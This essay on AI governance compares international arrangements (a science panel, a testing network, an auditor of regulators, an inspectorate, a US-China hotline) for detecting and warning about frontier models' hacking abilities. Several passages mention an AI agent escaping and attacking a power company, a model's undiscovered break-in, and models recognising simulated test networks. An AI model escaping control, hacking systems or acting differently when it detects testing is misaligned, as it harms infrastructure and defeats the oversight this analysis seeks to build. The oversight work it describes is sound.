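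If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick hotline call from Washington might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding by persuading Beijing that the attack was an accident. The call would be more credible if Chinese experts could see some of the agent's logs, and the two governments would need to agree in advance on which records they could share.

The channel also depends on each government knowing what its own companies' models have done. Anthropic took until August to discover a break-in one of its models had carried out in January, so even an honest government could have sent that warning seven months late. A government that receives no warnings cannot tell whether nothing has happened, nobody has noticed, or the other side has withheld a warning.

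## What kind of international body could do the work?

The September call asks UN members to explore creating an international institution but doesn't describe how it would work. The best-known proposal is from spring 2023, when Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders suggested an agency for superintelligence modeled on the IAEA. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single body faded within a year because the problems were too varied and the politics too complicated. It predicts a "regime complex" instead, a collection of overlapping bodies with different members and nobody in overall charge.

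*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four kinds of institution that earlier researchers proposed. Two, a fund for sharing AI's benefits and a joint research laboratory, would not check anyone's claims. The other two are a scientific panel and a monitoring organisation. The monitoring organisation could be a network of national institutes, an auditor of national regulators, or an inspectorate with its own access to models and data centres. The United States and China could also deal with each other directly.

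### A panel that reviews published evidence

A scientific panel is the easiest body to create, and UN members set one up in 2025. Such a panel can judge whether published studies support a general claim, for example that current models help novices hack. It needs respected scientists and a small secretariat, but no laboratory or cooperation from companies.

A panel can say little about an unreleased model because companies keep much of the newest evidence on frontier models to themselves. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that the first international report on AI safety, led by Bengio, could not use classified or proprietary data.

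Critics of a universal body expect it to be too slow, and the UN's climate panel is a good example. Representatives of 195 governments approve its summaries line by line, and a full cycle typically takes five to seven years. An AI report on that schedule would describe models that companies had long since replaced. Political bargaining can also weaken the findings. Ireland's representative dissented even from the first AI safety report, which governments did not edit, calling its tone "excessively negative".

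Pouget and colleagues recommend that governments help write a broad UN report over several years, while independent scientists publish a narrower report on advanced AI every year. The UN's panel has since shown that it can also publish quickly, with its brief on the July attack on Hugging Face. The objection about speed therefore applies mainly to texts that every government has to approve, though a faster panel would still depend on someone else to discover the facts.

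### A network whose members accept each other's results

National institutes could test models and agree to rely on each other's results. The testing network has many of the right members, and Microsoft has proposed something similar. Such a network could establish how often a particular version of a model completed an attack, and under what conditions. Its institutes would need early access to models without safeguards, and staff who can elicit a model's abilities. A small institute is affordable, since Australia's has A$29.9 million over four years, according to the Lowy Institute. Once it has a model, an institute can finish automated hacking tests in weeks.

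Accepting another institute's results saves work but also spreads mistakes. If one institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, every country that relies on it runs the same risk. A second, fully independent test with the same miss rate would reduce the chance that both miss it to 4%. But institutes that share software and prompts are not fully independent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the UK for helping other countries run tests by making its Inspect tool public, but a fault in Inspect could mislead all of them at once. Members could accept most results and repeat a random sample of the tests with different tools.

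A company might also look for the most lenient institute. The Carnegie Endowment warns that states can play overlapping bodies off against each other, and companies would have the same incentive. The network, not the company, should therefore decide which institute tests each model.

The network would be much less useful if the United States, its most important member, stopped taking part. The US missed the third joint testing exercise but remained in the network and helped publish its points of consensus in February 2026, so *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes too far in arguing that American withdrawal from joint testing has made the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". Still, other members could hardly rely on American results if the US government decided case by case whether to share them.

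### An auditor of national regulators

Trager and colleagues' proposal would leave testing to national regulators and have an international organisation audit those regulators. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification. They expect inspected states to prefer it, because it keeps foreigners away from their most valuable secrets. States that want to check a rival are likely to prefer direct verification, which gives more reliable information.

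An auditor could establish whether a regulator can test models and acts on the results, but it would learn about the models' abilities only through the regulator. Its staff would need access to the regulator's officials and files. Far fewer countries have frontier developers than have airlines, so it could manage with fewer auditors than ICAO's 114, though they would need the expertise to judge whether a hacking test is sound. A full audit would take months, but a regulator could answer a written question in days.

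A regulator may follow its rules perfectly and still rely on poor evidence. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) surveys 21 cases from national and international AI governance and argues that testing a model's outward behaviour is not enough to support the safety claims governments now ask for. An auditor would therefore have to examine the regulator's rules as well as its compliance with them.

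The United States presents a more basic problem, because its testing framework is voluntary and its hacking threshold is classified. International auditors might find that no regulator has clear legal powers and that officials could not show them the test.

### An inspectorate with its own access

Support for an inspectorate has grown again. One example is AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want an agreement like those in nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would also need inspectors to enforce its cap on training.

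An inspectorate could find out more than any other kind of body. Its staff could test a model before employees started using it, compare the result with the company's own logs, and check how much compute went into training. They would need a legal right to enter offices and data centres. Based on METR's team of six at Anthropic, ten companies would require roughly 60 evaluators, plus engineers and data-centre inspectors.

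Inspectors already inside a company could report a problem within hours, but getting them there and developing the methods they need would take years. Harack and colleagues think that even after five years of serious effort, states might not be able to verify an agreement on detecting and responding to emergencies involving AI computing.

**Theft and dangerous knowledge.** An organisation that held every company's weights and attack transcripts would be an obvious target for spies. Inspectors can avoid this by working on each company's premises and taking away only their conclusions. If two states don't trust each other's buildings, Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre in a neutral country. Both sides would control what went in and out, and each could reserve the right to wipe the machines. Using several centres in different countries would prevent any one host from winning concessions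 by threatening to close its centre.

This answer is incomplete. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a neutral data centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Their method also can't by itself verify the work of a model that uses outside tools such as the internet. AI agents that hack depend on such tools, so testers would have to build an imitation network inside the centre, though some models can recognise imitations.

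**Dependence on companies for expertise.** Inspectors will remember the secrets they learn, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any state or leading AI company for some years after they leave. That would protect companies but make it harder to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for those companies. A strict ban would even stop inspectors on loan from a national institute from returning to it. The inspectorate could pay people during the ban and recruit more from universities. It could also read transcripts with open-weight models on its own computers, to avoid relying on a company's product to assess that company. Inspectors would still need the developer's engineers to explain how an unfamiliar system worked, and should have the power to report a company that refused.

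**Refusal by the leading states.** Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China favours a role for the UN but has not offered foreign inspectors access to its laboratories. Supporters of an inspectorate currently have no good answer to this. They can argue that mutual inspections would give Washington information about Chinese models that it cannot get otherwise. They can also argue for preparing an inspectorate now, because methods and trained staff take years to develop, while a serious incident could change politicians' minds in weeks. But the inspectorate could not yet enter the laboratories that matter most.

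### A deal between Washington and Beijing

Two governments can check each other without a new organisation. The two leading AI powers could appoint their own experts and agree on what to exchange. Harack and colleagues observe that institutions are particularly valuable for complicated arrangements among three or more states.

The current talks date from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors (Brookings, 2026). US and Chinese officials discussed early warnings of threats before the September summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

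Washington also has a selfish reason to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the US. That keeps both governments talking, but it also gives each a reason to reveal as little as possible.

Each government can learn through the channel only what the other decides to tell it. The channel needs a few people on duty in each capital who understand AI and can reach their leaders, and a warning could then arrive within minutes. Joint tests would take longer to arrange. EconoTimes reports that Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary did not mention such checks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes only an exchange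 of views on risks and benefits. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

A warning could also do harm. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice of an incident or how to respond. One side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Other countries might hear nothing, even if the model was operating on their networks.

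### A model that improves between two tests

Suppose an outside institute tests a company's model on 1 March and is due back on 1 September. The test is a simulated 50-step network attack, and the agreed threshold is success in half of attempts. The company has no plans to release the model, but its staff use it every day.

The company keeps training the model and halves its error rate on each step every month. The success rate rises from 0.5% on 1 March to 8% on 1 April, 28% on 1 May and 53% on 1 June. The institute makes 100 attempts in March and sees no successes, which is likely at a rate of 0.5%. By June the model has crossed the threshold, and the next test is three months away.

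The table assumes that each arrangement is fully working and that the company's home country takes part.

| Arrangement | First outsider to notice | Who would hear about it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Nobody, unless the company publishes its results or something goes wrong | Every government, probably months later | Explain the danger and recommend better tests |
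| Network of institutes | The institute that returns in September | Other institutes, if the company and home state allow it | Advise the company and warn defenders |
| Auditor of regulators | The national regulator, if companies must report improvements | The auditor, then member governments | The regulator could restrict the model, and other members could press it to act |
| Inspectorate | Inspectors inside the company, on 1 May | The home state and the inspectorate's governing council | Require stronger security or a pause, if the treaty allows it |
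| US-China channel | The home government, if the company tells it | The other government, if the first chooses to call | Prepare defences and avoid misunderstandings |

The company would normally know first, from its own tests. The arrangements differ mainly in how soon it would have to tell someone else.

An auditor might ask every regulator at the start of each quarter whether a company was using a stronger model, and allow ten days for a reply. The July reply would arrive on 11 July, about six weeks after the model crossed the threshold and seven weeks before the scheduled test, but it would reveal the model only if the regulator knew about it.

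Inspectors with access to the company's monthly scores could act before the model crossed the threshold. If the warning level were 10%, they would raise the alarm on 1 May, when the score was 28%, about four weeks before the model reached 50%. The company could use that time to limit staff access, protect the weights and give software makers a chance to fix the flaws the model could exploit.

A network could get almost the same warning from an honest company if its members replaced the fixed date with a rule that the company must call in an institute when its own tests reach 10%. This would cost much less than permanent inspectors. A dishonest company could ignore the rule, and the network would find out only from an employee or at the September test. Permanent inspectors could catch the company by reading its logs, unless it had moved the work to a data centre they didn't know about.

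The US-China channel would probably not be used, because it handles incidents and none has occurred. The home government may also see a model that can break into networks as an advantage and prefer not to tell its rival.

Warning everybody at once could be dangerous too, because thieves would learn which company had a model worth stealing. An auditor or inspectorate could first inform the company's home state and a small council. It could then tell all members which kinds of system to protect, and name the company only after the model's weights were secure.

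### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments would have no part in the early decisions in this case, even though the model might attack their hospitals and banks. They might reasonably object that a few countries would write the tests, run them and decide who received the results. The testing network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America.

A scientific panel can include every region but cannot give its members access to models. A body that audits countries can also include all of them, but it could treat poorer ones unfairly, because a country with no AI regulator would fail its audit even if it had no frontier developer and few advanced chips. The body could avoid this by auditing only countries with frontier developers or large AI data centres. Other countries would still have full votes on the rules and a right to receive warnings.

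They would also need their own experts to judge what they were told. Macron told the General Assembly that every region should be able to examine the systems it uses, saying "We must build the capacity to audit these models". If ten countries shared an institute with the same budget as Australia's, each would pay about A$750,000 a year. Its staff could start by testing open-weight models and then take part in the network's joint tests. Their knowledge of local languages would be useful there, since safeguards and AI judges have performed unevenly across languages.

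Inspectors from countries without frontier AI companies may be more trusted. The Lowy Institute argues that a country with its own laboratories might inspect them leniently, or use inspections to spy on competitors. The United States and China would more easily accept a team drawn from American allies such as Australia, countries close to China, and countries close to neither. It would have less experience with frontier models, so it would need training before anyone could rely on its findings.

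### Starting without the United States or China

Countries could create an international AI body without unanimous agreement. In 1996, a single state could block the nuclear test-ban treaty because the negotiators worked by consensus, so Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly for a vote. Supporters of an AI body could do the same, but a General Assembly vote would not give the body access to laboratories in California or Beijing.

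A scientific panel loses the least if the United States and China don't join, because it can still read what their companies publish. If American and Chinese scientists didn't take part either, the panel would lose some of the people best able to interpret that evidence.

The network already operates without China, and can test Chinese models whose weights are public. Without the US as well, its members could still test European models and any American ones that companies chose to share. They would usually see the most capable American models only after release, and might never see the ones that companies kept for their own use.

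An auditor could start with the EU, Britain, Japan and other willing governments as members. It would learn something about American models indirectly, by examining how the EU's AI Office handled those on sale in Europe. Members could make access to their markets depend on the auditor's results, but that would give them little influence over a model that its developer never sold.

An inspectorate would lose the most, because about nine-tenths of the leading AI computing power would be beyond its reach. It could still train staff and test its methods in countries that agreed. The Lowy Institute suggests voluntary pilots in Australia, which has 160 data centres and 90 more in development. Inspectors there could learn whether power meters can reliably distinguish AI training from other work and whether companies can tolerate the equipment, but not what the newest American or Chinese models can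 do.
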